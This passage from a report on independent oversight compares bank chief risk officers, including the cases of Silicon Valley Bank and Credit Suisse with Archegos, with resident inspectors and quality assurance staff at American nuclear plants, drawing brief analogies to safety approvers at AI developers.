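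Separating the chair from the chief executive helps a risk officer because a complaint to the board no longer goes to a meeting run by the person she is complaining about. The effect of the suitability checks is less certain, since they make it harder to appoint someone unqualified but a qualified officer can still be timid. Some countries were also late to implement the directive. Luxembourg's government approved a bill to implement part of it only on 13 February 2026, according to the Chambre des Députés' *8705* (2026).

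Britain has mostly loosened its rules. It abolished its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators began consulting on ways to lighten the Senior Managers Regime, and in October the regulators cut the longest deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from eight years to four.

### Statistical evidence

Several researchers have tested whether banks with stronger risk officers fare better. The best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), covers about 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It uses a risk management index that includes whether each bank had a CRO, whether she was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, how her pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

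They then compared the index with tail risk, measured by how much a bank's shares lost on their worst trading days. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share returns held up better. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

The index measures a risk officer's standing better than her independence. It counts high pay as a sign of influence but does not show whether that pay depended on the business the officer was checking. A bank could also score well even if its chief executive were free to dismiss the officer.

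In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared several hundred American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. This is the most direct evidence for a board reporting line, but it comes from one crisis and measures how shareholders fared rather than how much risk the banks took or what their failure would have cost everyone else.

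Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reported a more troubling result in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks increased their use of new and risky derivatives after appointing a CRO. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a loan or a currency.) They offer two explanations. Many of the new officers promoted these products because they saw their job as raising returns for shareholders. Managers on the trading desks may also have policed themselves less once someone else was officially in charge of risk.

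The second explanation would apply even to a brave and well-protected officer, because it concerns how her colleagues respond to having a risk officer. However, a bank planning to expand in derivatives had good reason to hire a risk officer first, so the appointment may have been a sign of the expansion rather than a cause. Banks also use some derivatives to reduce risk, so holding more of them does not necessarily mean losing money on them.

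All three studies rely on years before the new rules took effect, when most banks chose how much power to give a CRO. A cautious board is likely to hire a strong CRO and also to avoid dangerous loans. Its bank will do well in a crisis even if the CRO contributes nothing, but a statistical comparison will make the CRO appear responsible. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to reduce this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks. But if a new chief executive arrives after a scare, promotes the CRO and sells the riskiest assets in the same year, the chief executive has caused both the rise in the index and the fall in risk.

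Simple comparisons between banks could make CROs look either more or less useful than they are. They could look less useful because a regulator may insist that a bank in trouble appoint one, so that CROs appear to cluster at bad banks.

A legal requirement offers a better test because it forces the change on banks that had not chosen it. The Dodd-Frank Act led to a requirement for a board risk committee at holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets, and for a CRO as well at those with more than $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed at companies that had to add these features and at companies that did not. It also compared companies just above each threshold with those just below it. It found no effect on risk from either the committee or the CRO.

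This result is more informative about mandatory rules than the earlier correlations are, but it has limits. Few American banks have close to $50 billion in assets, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Large banks also faced new stress tests and capital rules in the same years. The study tested whether having a CRO matters, so it can't show whether a well-protected CRO does better than a weak one.

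Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, that setting up a board risk committee did not on average reduce a bank's risk. They argue that this doesn't mean the committees failed, because banks make money by taking risks, and a good committee helps a bank take the amount it intended, which may be more than before. On this view, a fall in total risk is the wrong measure, and researchers would have to look for losses that the board had not knowingly accepted, which are much harder to count.

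None of these studies isolates the effect of protecting a risk officer from dismissal or of securing her budget. The case for both rules still rests mainly on histories like those of HBOS and Lehman, and on the reasoning that people are slower to contradict someone who can dismiss them.

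## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: failures under the new rules

At HBOS and Lehman, senior risk officers argued for caution and then lost their posts. After regulators rewrote the rules, risk management failed in other ways at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client defaulted, although its risk staff had watched the danger grow for a year. SVB collapsed in March 2023 after going most of the previous year without a chief risk officer.

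### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. As these customers deposited more money, the bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

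A bank that holds long-term bonds can lose money when interest rates rise. Suppose it uses deposits that pay no interest to buy a $100 bond paying 1.5 per cent a year. If rates rise to 4.5 per cent and depositors demand that much, the bank pays $4.50 a year to earn $1.50. If it sells the bond to repay depositors, it takes a loss, because buyers can now get 4.5 per cent elsewhere.

The losses on SVB's bonds grew as interest rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 per cent between March and December 2022. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), citing a company filing, reports that Laura Izurieta stopped acting as chief risk officer in April 2022 and left the company in October, and that Kim Olson took over in December.

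| Date | Chief risk officer | Interest-rate and withdrawal risk |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Izurieta is in the post | Unrealised losses on bonds are about $1.6 billion |
| April 2022 | Izurieta gives up the role | SVB changes its deposit model in response to a breach of its interest-rate limit |
| July 2022 | The post is empty | SVB begins failing its own tests of whether it could withstand heavy withdrawals |
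| October 2022 | Izurieta leaves the company | Managers tell supervisors that they now expect interest income to fall |
| December 2022 | Olson takes over | Unrealised losses are about $17.7 billion, against capital of $15.5 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | Olson is in the post | California's regulator closes the bank after a run |

Fox Business' *Silicon Valley Bank had no official chief risk officer ahead of collapse* dates Izurieta's change of role to 29 April and the announcement of Olson's hiring to 4 January 2023. Olson had previously been a CRO at Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, according to SVB, but she had been in her new job for only about three months when the bank failed.

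The OIG writes that SVB's management removed Izurieta because of concerns about her experience and qualifications. Banking Dive reports that she signed a "without cause" separation agreement and stayed for six months in a non-executive role to help with the transition. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can dismiss someone it considers underqualified without accusing her of misconduct. Neither suggests that she lost the job for giving unwelcome warnings. If the concerns were justified, SVB was right to replace her, but it should have had someone ready to take over.

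On paper, the post was well protected. The CRO reported directly to the board's risk committee, which was also responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing her, according to Fortune (2023). She also reported to the chief executive, but only "on an administrative basis", according to a company filing quoted in nongaap's *SIVB*. This arrangement is close to what the Basel guidelines recommend. But if management removed Izurieta, as the OIG writes, the committee either agreed or let the executives make a decision that was the committee's responsibility.

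The risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before. Banking Dive suggests it may have been trying to make up for the missing officer. The extra meetings were of limited use because the committee still depended on management for information. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review found that management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the bank's difficulty in raising cash until November 2022. According to the OIG, board committees did not sufficiently challenge the risk information they received, and examiners found that directors lacked experience managing risk at a large financial institution.

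The executives had little financial reason to volunteer bad news. Through 2022, SVB tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. According to the OIG, weak risk management would not have reduced an executive's bonus. If SVB paid its CRO on the same terms, her pay also depended on the profits she was supposed to question.

### How SVB made its risks look smaller

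SVB had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, the month Izurieta stepped aside, it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. A bank that expects cheap deposits to stay for ten years can hold ten-year bonds with little apparent risk, because it doesn't expect to replace the deposits at higher rates. The new assumptions therefore reduced SVB's measured risk while its bonds stayed the same. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* notes that, according to the review, SVB hired a consultant that same month to report that its deposits were safer than before.

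SVB did something similar after it began failing its internal tests for heavy withdrawals in July. Managers made the tests less demanding, and they arranged more ways to borrow, but too slowly. During 2022 the bank also removed its hedges, contracts that would have offset some of its losses from rising rates, because it expected rates to fall. The OIG calls removing them completely a significant error.

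A CRO is supposed to challenge decisions like these. Izurieta held the post for nearly all of April, so the vacancy may not explain that month's change. She may have known about the change or even supported it.

### The rules that applied to SVB

The main rule on chief risk officers that applied to SVB was the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY. The OCC's standards, which require the board's consent to remove a chief risk executive, did not apply because SVB had a state charter rather than a national one.

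Official accounts differ on when SVB came under the stricter standards that include Regulation YY. The OIG gives the second quarter of 2021, when the company's average assets over four quarters reached $100 billion. The Federal Reserve's review gives July 2022. Most likely, the OIG counted from when SVB crossed the threshold and the review counted from the end of a transition period. Under the later date, SVB had already been without a CRO for two months when the duty to appoint one took effect, and it went about five more months without one. The regulation sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, so it was unclear how long SVB could search before it was in breach.

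The Virginia Bankers Association, whose industry wanted looser rules, correctly notes that Congress kept the CRO requirement for banks of SVB's size when it loosened other rules in 2018. SVB's CRO vacancy therefore did not result from Congress dropping the requirement. As part of the loosening, however, the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which by its own estimate delayed that supervision of SVB by at least three years.

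### Supervisors who waited for more evidence

The Federal Reserve (2023) called SVB's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank" when it announced the review, and admitted that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses. In February 2021 examiners told SVB that they were pursuing an enforcement action over its technology risks, then dropped it. Later that year they discussed downgrading the bank's management rating, but officials postponed the ratings by six months to gather more evidence.

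On 31 May 2022, a month after Izurieta stepped aside, the Federal Reserve (2022) told SVB that its governance and risk management were below the standard it expected. It downgraded the bank on 17 August. In the accompanying letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) later published, supervisors said they would "shortly" begin an enforcement action to hold the board and executives accountable. The enforcement agreement was still a draft when SVB failed the following March. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

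In June 2022 a Federal Reserve surveillance team listed SVB among the institutions with the largest unrealised losses and warned that heavy withdrawals could force them to sell assets at a loss. The examiners responsible for SVB did not follow up on the warning. In their August letter, they treated the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as a source of safety. The bonds were unlikely to default, but they lost value as interest rates rose.

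The Federal Reserve partly blames a change in its policy after 2018. Supervisors told the reviewers they felt pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising a bank. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the OIG is more critical of the supervisory staff and puts less weight on the looser rules. The disagreement matters for designing new protections because stricter rules will achieve little if examiners are slow to use the powers they already have.

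### Would a risk officer have saved SVB?

A CRO serving throughout 2022 might have changed some decisions but probably would not have saved the bank. SVB's securities holdings had already grown from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, and Izurieta was CRO when they reached that size. The long series of limit breaches also began years before the vacancy.

The best argument that the vacancy mattered is that a respected CRO might have persuaded the bank to keep its hedges or sell some bonds. Unrealised losses were only about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021, so protecting the portfolio early in 2022 would have been much cheaper than waiting. But the CRO would have had to convince executives who were paid for short-term profits, and Regulation YY gave her no power to stop them.

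She could more plausibly have made the collapse less chaotic. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after that. SVB had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it did not have the right collateral in place. The Federal Reserve thinks that better preparation would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly. Its *Key Takeaways* say that the stricter capital and cash requirements SVB did not have to meet also "may not have prevented the firm's failure".

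### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk officers throughout its dealings with Archegos Capital Management, a firm that invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. After Archegos defaulted, the bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records. The lawyers found that the bank's risk controls had revealed the danger, but both the business and the risk staff had failed to act on it. They found no fraud by the bank's staff and no shortage of risk controls.

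Archegos bet on shares largely through swaps. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos when a share rose, and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. The bank usually bought the shares to cover what it might owe. If Archegos could not pay, Credit Suisse would be left holding shares that had lost value. It therefore required a deposit, called initial margin, to cover what it might lose before it could sell them.

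In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins, and Credit Suisse cut them from an average of about 20 per cent to 7.5 per cent. The bank also fixed the margin in dollars at the start of each swap, so the margin covered a smaller share of the position as prices rose. If a $100 million position doubled in value, for example, the bank would still hold $7.5 million, or 3.75 per cent of the position. The bank had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice.

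A credit risk team at Credit Suisse, formally independent of the business, set two main limits for Archegos. The first was $20 million on potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the most extreme 5 per cent of outcomes. Archegos's potential exposure was more than ten times that limit by April 2020 and nearly $530 million by August. The second was $250 million on the bank's exposure to Archegos in a simulated market crash. That exposure reached $828 million on 22 July 2020 and stayed over the limit almost every week until Archegos defaulted.

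Staff found reasons to discount both warnings. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and many people no longer trusted the results. The business argued for a milder simulated crash, in which shares in developed markets fell by 20 per cent instead of 30, and the risk staff agreed. Archegos failed the milder test too. In early 2021 the credit risk team lowered Archegos's credit rating and at the same time recommended raising its potential exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million for clients with that rating. The CRO of the investment bank approved the exception.

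### Who knew, and why nobody raised the margin

As early as September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the team managing risk inside the business was short of staff and "run by a salesperson learning the role". His supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the Archegos risk properly. They raised this with the team, which said that progress was being made.

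Later that month the case went to a new committee on risky clients, co-chaired by the investment bank's CRO. The committee set no deadline for fixing the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. By then Archegos had positions of about $20 billion in the bank's swap business, four times the next-largest client's. The committee decided to move Archegos to a system that adjusted margin automatically, or to ask for another $250 million if there was no progress within about a week.

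Credit Suisse was afraid of losing Archegos as a client. When the credit risk team proposed asking for $1 billion in additional margin in February 2021, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". It then asked for $750 million and accepted $500 million, most of which Archegos already held at Credit Suisse. Risk staff sometimes made the same argument. In late 2020, credit risk staff supported temporarily raising one of the bank's internal limits, warning that a sudden margin increase could irreversibly damage the relationship. The senior risk officer in Britain approved the higher limit without comment.

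In February 2021 software engineers calculated that if Credit Suisse applied the margin rules it already used for Archegos's ordinary share trading to the swaps, Archegos would have to post another $3 billion. The lawyers also found no evidence that the head of risk inside the business shared this figure with the independent risk staff. He asked for less strict rules instead, and Archegos ignored the resulting proposal. Between 11 and 19 March, while the proposal went unanswered, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of excess margin that Archegos had asked to withdraw. Both the business's risk team and the independent credit risk team approved the payments.

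Credit Suisse's group chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March 2021, two days before the bank declared it in default. Even direct access to the board would not have helped her while her subordinates did not report the problem to her.

### Choosing and cutting the risk staff

The head of risk inside the business had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on one of the bank's trading platforms, including several years dealing with Archegos as a client, and had never held a risk job. The heads of the business picked him in February 2020 after his predecessor died suddenly, and he reported to them. Jo Dawson had similarly moved from responsibility for sales to overseeing risk at HBOS, but his post was more junior than hers and belonged to the business, so rules on the independence of a bank's CRO did not protect it.

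Credit Suisse had also been cutting its independent risk staff. Of the 94 managing directors who worked in risk in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. About 80 per cent of the new managing directors came from internal promotions, so the bank lost experience even where it filled the posts. Senior credit risk staff said the American hedge fund team was often too short-staffed to investigate limit breaches on time. The team also could not see Archegos's individual positions on its own system and had to ask the business's risk staff for them.

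Credit Suisse ousted nine executives and recouped about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. *Risk.net* argued in *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* that the Paul, Weiss investigation left a question about senior managers unanswered, because the lawyers did not discuss the requirement in American swap rules that a unit's board or chief executive review quarterly reports on its risks.

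In July 2023, after UBS had taken over Credit Suisse, the Federal Reserve fined UBS $268.5 million for Credit Suisse's unsafe management of the risk from Archegos, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined two Credit Suisse companies £87 million. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, announced its finding that month that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law.

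### Vacancy, alignment and weak enforcement

An empty post, a risk officer aligned with the business and a supervisor who does not enforce the rules need different remedies. An empty post is the easiest to detect, because anyone can ask who holds the job. A company can prepare by naming a deputy who takes over with full powers. It can also forbid executives to loosen risk limits or models while the post is empty, unless the board agrees. Protection from dismissal does not solve this problem, because a board may remove an officer for good reasons and still have nobody to do her work.

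Alignment with the business is harder to detect and can affect people whose independence looks sound on paper. Credit Suisse's credit risk staff did not report to the business, yet they came to worry about keeping its client. Job security would have protected compliant officers as well as those willing to object. It matters more who chooses the officer, what she did before and whether senior managers back junior staff who object. Clear rules also help by leaving staff less room to accommodate the business. After the client's default, Credit Suisse introduced compulsory minimum margins and strict time limits for correcting breaches, so staff no longer had to argue the same points with the business every month.

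Weak enforcement can make even accurate warnings useless. Supervisors repeatedly criticised SVB's risk management, but the Federal Reserve found that the bank's board often treated their findings as a compliance exercise. The supervisors kept looking for more proof until the bank failed. The OCC and the FDIC have since raised the standard of proof for their own examiners in an August 2026 rule. An examiner who finds a vacant risk post at a profitable bank may now struggle to meet that standard.

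## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and supervises American nuclear plants, stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. These inspectors work for the NRC rather than the plant, so the main threats to their independence are closeness to the people they inspect and weak support from their own agency.

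The plant also employs its own safety staff, whose position is closer to that of a safety approver at an AI developer. Federal rules protect them too, in different ways.

### How the programme began

Inspectors used to travel to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing and evaluating inspections, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

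In June 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a two-year trial with two inspectors based at or near reactor sites. The NRC's commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident strengthened the case for resident inspectors, but at first it delayed their placement because the NRC diverted staff to the emergency. By the end of September the NRC had 40 inspectors at resident sites, against a goal of 49, and planned to have 157 a year later. Its action plan after the accident called for at least one resident at every site and more at sites with several reactors. By 1981 every operating site had one.

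Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual chapter that governs inspections, a site with one or two reactors now normally has two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors has three. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

### What an inspector does in a week

On an ordinary day a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches staff test or repair important equipment. She asks employees whether they have safety concerns. She also reads the plant's records of problems its staff have found, to check that they were fixed. Her manager at the regional office should talk to her several times a week.

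At least one resident inspector or qualified substitute should cover the site from Monday to Friday. Inspectors must also spend a combined 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends and holidays, on a schedule the plant's staff cannot predict. A year contains more than 5,000 such hours, so the night shift usually works without an inspector present.

The NRC acknowledges that even in the daytime, its inspections cover only small samples of what a plant does. Inspectors pick the activities that could pose the greatest danger rather than choosing at random. If the plant handles those well, the agency infers that the plant's procedures work elsewhere too. This makes good use of a small staff, but it depends on inspectors knowing in advance which activities are the most dangerous.

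### What keeps an inspector independent

The NRC hires, pays and promotes its resident inspectors, and their pay does not depend on how much electricity a plant sells. Federal civil service law generally requires an agency to show cause before dismissing an established employee.

Federal ethics rules also bar inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on an NRC list, which includes plant owners. A separate criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. It also applies while an inspector is negotiating for a job with the company concerned. These rules are stricter than those for bank risk officers. EU law generally requires banks to pay part of those officers' bonuses in shares.

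Friendships are harder to regulate because residents typically live near the plant, and many of their neighbours may work there. The NRC discourages residents from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. It has not banned social contact, and a ban might be impractical in a small town.

The NRC relies on managers to notice when an inspector has lost her objectivity. Under Chapter 0102 of its inspection manual, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, a manager should watch each inspector at work at least once a year and must assess her objectivity in her annual review. The chapter defines objectivity as freedom from both "partiality and antagonism". It also requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, where they can see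 how different staff do the same work.

Senior regional managers also ask plant executives what they think of the NRC's oversight. This can expose an unfair inspector, but it also lets a plant complain about one who is merely demanding. Managers must check that a complaint is valid before they act on it, which gives inspectors some protection. Still, an inspector who knows her managers will ask the plant about her work has a reason to avoid arguments with it.

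An inspector must normally leave a plant after ten years, whether or not anyone thinks she has grown close to the staff, and a promotion at the same site does not restart the count. She should not normally return until she has spent at least four years on other assignments. The NRC therefore moves her just when she knows the plant best. To reduce the loss of knowledge, it can send her successor up to a year early.

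Access is an outsider's most important protection. Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations entitles a resident inspector to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once she has identified herself and met the security and radiation rules. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* adds that the operator must ensure its staff do not announce her arrival or presence unless she asks them to. Without this rule, a call from the gate could give a crew time to prepare for her visit.

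The operator must also give the resident inspector an office where nobody can see or overhear her conversations, according to an older copy of the NRC rule. An employee can therefore raise a safety concern with her in private, although colleagues might still notice him going in.

### Who pays for inspections

Plant owners pay for most of this work through fees. By law, the NRC must recover as much of its annual budget as practicable from those it serves, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog. The agency bills an inspector's hours to the plant where she does the work, according to an NRC staff paper. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, investigating a problem for another 40 hours would cost the owner $12,000.

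The owner therefore gains from shorter inspections, but it cannot stop paying over a finding it dislikes, as an AI developer can with an outside evaluator it hires.

Congress still has to authorise the NRC's spending, so fees do not make its budget secure. When funding lapsed in late 2025, the agency's rules allowed residents to keep inspecting, but much of the work that supported them stopped. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) reported red ratings for the completion of routine inspections and for residents' experience at other sites. He attributed both to the shutdown and expected them to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices were also less than 90 per cent staffed during the year, although staffing had improved.

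### From a finding to a penalty

Suppose a resident inspector reads a test record and notices that a backup cooling pump failed its test, although the crew recorded a pass. She tells the plant's managers at once. The operating licence specifies how long the reactor may run without that pump. If the staff cannot repair it in time, they must shut the reactor down.

The inspector has no authority to stop the plant, but once she establishes that a pump has failed, the licence determines whether the plant must shut down. That gives her finding force and leaves the managers little room to argue that the pump doesn't matter. This works only because the NRC and the operator agreed on the licence's limit before anyone knew which pump would fail or what the repair would cost.

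The inspector and her managers then decide how serious the violation was. If it was minor, they leave it to the plant's own system for correcting problems, and Chapter 0102 forbids inspectors from tracking such issues over time. If it was more than minor, they record it in an inspection report and rate its effect on safety as green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. A rating above green can lead to extra inspections. For some violations, including deliberate ones, the agency can also fine the operator.

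Before the report comes out, the inspector presents her findings at a closing meeting to the plant's managers, who should not be surprised by them. She has to explain that the findings are preliminary, because her own managers, who oversee both the safety rating and any enforcement decision, may still change them.

If an inspector sees a dangerous act about to happen, she must alert the plant immediately and make every reasonable attempt to prevent it. She may not let it continue so that the NRC has a stronger case later. In other situations, the NRC tells inspectors to say whether the plant complies with the agency's rules and not to tell managers what to do. Only the commission, or senior officials acting for it, can order a reactor to shut down.

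This division makes sense because a shutdown is expensive and inspectors at different plants might judge the same fault differently. It also spares an inspector from imposing that expense alone on people she will see the next morning. But the officials who decide have less direct knowledge of the evidence and are more exposed to political and commercial pressure. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but senior officials let the plant keep running for several more weeks.

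### The plant's own safety staff

Plant employees do far more checking than the NRC does. Since 1970 the NRC's rules, in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, have required each operator to run a quality assurance programme. The programme's staff check that others have designed, built, repaired and tested safety equipment correctly. Like a safety approver at an AI developer, they work for the company whose plans they may have to delay.

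Criterion I of Appendix B covers the independence of the operator's quality assurance staff. The operator must set out their authority in writing, and they must be free to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Whoever is responsible for the programme must also have direct access to the managers needed to do that job.

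Criterion I identifies the main pressure on these employees, cost and schedule, more plainly than most of the bank rules do. Late repairs cost money, and an inspector who rejects a weld delays the repair further. But the NRC doesn't specify how much independence is "sufficient". The criterion does not require a reporting line to the board, and it has no clause on dismissal, pay or budget. An operator could meet it by having the quality manager report to an executive who is also responsible for finishing the work on time, if it could convince the NRC that the manager was independent enough.

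The operator cannot later weaken the arrangement on its own. It describes its quality programme to the NRC, and under section 50.54(a) of the regulations it needs the agency's approval before it reduces what it has promised. A company can weaken a safety policy it wrote for itself without such approval.

Appendix B also lets operators set hold points, stages beyond which work cannot continue without a designated person's consent. An operator might require an inspector to approve the steel reinforcement before a crew pours concrete over it, a step that would be hard to reverse. The approval that an AI developer might require is much more like a hold point than like a bank risk officer's warning, although a weld inspector has clearer standards for refusing than an AI safety officer would.

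### Protection from retaliation

Section 50.7 of the same regulations provides some of the job protection that Criterion I lacks. It prohibits operators and their contractors from retaliating against an employee for reporting a possible violation of nuclear safety requirements to the NRC or to her employer. It also protects her if she refuses to take part in an illegal practice and has told the employer why it is illegal. Retaliation includes dismissal and worse pay or working conditions.

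In the 1980s federal courts disagreed about whether the underlying law protected someone who had complained only inside the company. That was a serious gap for quality inspectors, whose job is to report problems internally, and Congress closed it in 1992.

An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay. She has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The NRC can separately fine the operator or take action against its licence.

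This burden of proof could have mattered to Paul Moore, because HBOS's motives for dismissing him remain disputed. Under the nuclear standard, once Moore had shown that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, HBOS would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. Section 50.7 also bars agreements that stop an employee from reporting safety violations to the NRC, which restricts confidentiality terms like those in Moore's settlement.

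Section 50.7, though, mostly helps employees after retaliation has occurred. A quality manager who loses her post may spend years in litigation, whereas bank rules that require the board's consent can prevent a dismissal. Her employer can also still dismiss her for reasons unrelated to her reports, so the motive may be disputed. She also needs to identify a possible violation, which is easier in an industry with thousands of pages of requirements than at an AI developer, where no rule sets how conclusive a safety test has to be.

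### Fewer inspection hours and longer postings

The NRC has reduced inspections considerably since 2025. It cites the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, and Executive Order 14300, which ordered reform of the agency.

The first cut reduced how much inspectors sample. Each inspection procedure gives a range, such as four to eight pumps, and inspectors used to aim for a number in between. In 2025 the agency told them to aim for the minimum, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

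In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced wider changes that it expected to reduce routine inspection hours by about 38 per cent. Each operating plant will keep at least two residents, who will take on more focused reviews so that visiting teams can come less often. The NRC (2026) also plans to inspect remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

In June 2025, the NRC (2025) told teams on two-week inspections to plan the second week as fully remote, but a year later it instructed them in its manual to complete both weeks on site unless a manager decided otherwise.

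The NRC argues that plants have performed well for years and that inspectors should concentrate on the greatest risks. Aird describes a review of how many problems inspectors had found using each procedure, how much the area it covered mattered to safety, what might happen if nobody inspected that area, and what inspectors thought. That is a reasonable way to find wasted effort. But a procedure may turn up few problems because operators know inspectors will look, and records from years of regular inspection cannot show how operators would behave without it.

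The effects of the cuts will also be hard to judge. The NRC has changed the test for whether a finding is more than minor, and it expects the change to reduce the number of findings of very low safety significance. If the number of findings falls after 2026, the cause could be safer plants, fewer inspection hours or the new test.

On 3 April 2026 the NRC approved a new security inspection programme that will use about half the resources of the old one. The agency has run mock attacks to test plants' guards since 1991. By 2028 operators will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). An operator that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass, so the rigour of the tests will depend largely on how closely the NRC reviews the plan for each attack.

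ExchangeMonitor's *House members seek on-site NRC inspectors at retired nuclear plants* (2025) reports that a House Democrat and a House Republican planned to reintroduce a bill to keep a resident inspector at plants during decommissioning.

Longer postings are the change that most directly affects inspectors' independence. From 1997 the NRC limited residents to seven years at one plant. In 2024 it introduced a more flexible process that allowed exceptions but still described seven years as the maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) criticised the guidance as inconsistent. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years.

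The commission made the change because it could not fill the posts. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that requiring inspectors to move at least every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them. A vacant post provides no protection, as Silicon Valley Bank found, so a slightly greater risk of familiarity may be worth accepting to keep the posts filled. Safford (2025), the commission's secretary, recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the agency will assess how the change affects recruitment and retention. The commission did not ask for a similar assessment of how it affects objectivity.

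## Davis-Besse, Fukushima and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

A resident inspector finds problems, but officials above her decide what the agency does about them. Those officials may not see why a problem matters, may worry about what a shutdown would cost the plant's owner, or may answer to politicians who want more nuclear power. Investigators found such weaknesses in the oversight of Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid nearly ate through the top of a reactor, and Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down. The dispute over President Trump's changes to the NRC since 2025 is about the same weaknesses.

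### How acid ate through the reactor head at Davis-Besse

High-pressure water cools the reactor at Davis-Besse. Operators add boric acid to the water because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps them control the reaction. The acid does little harm inside the reactor vessel, which has a stainless steel lining. But the vessel's lid, or head, is mostly a less resistant steel that the acid can corrode from the outside.

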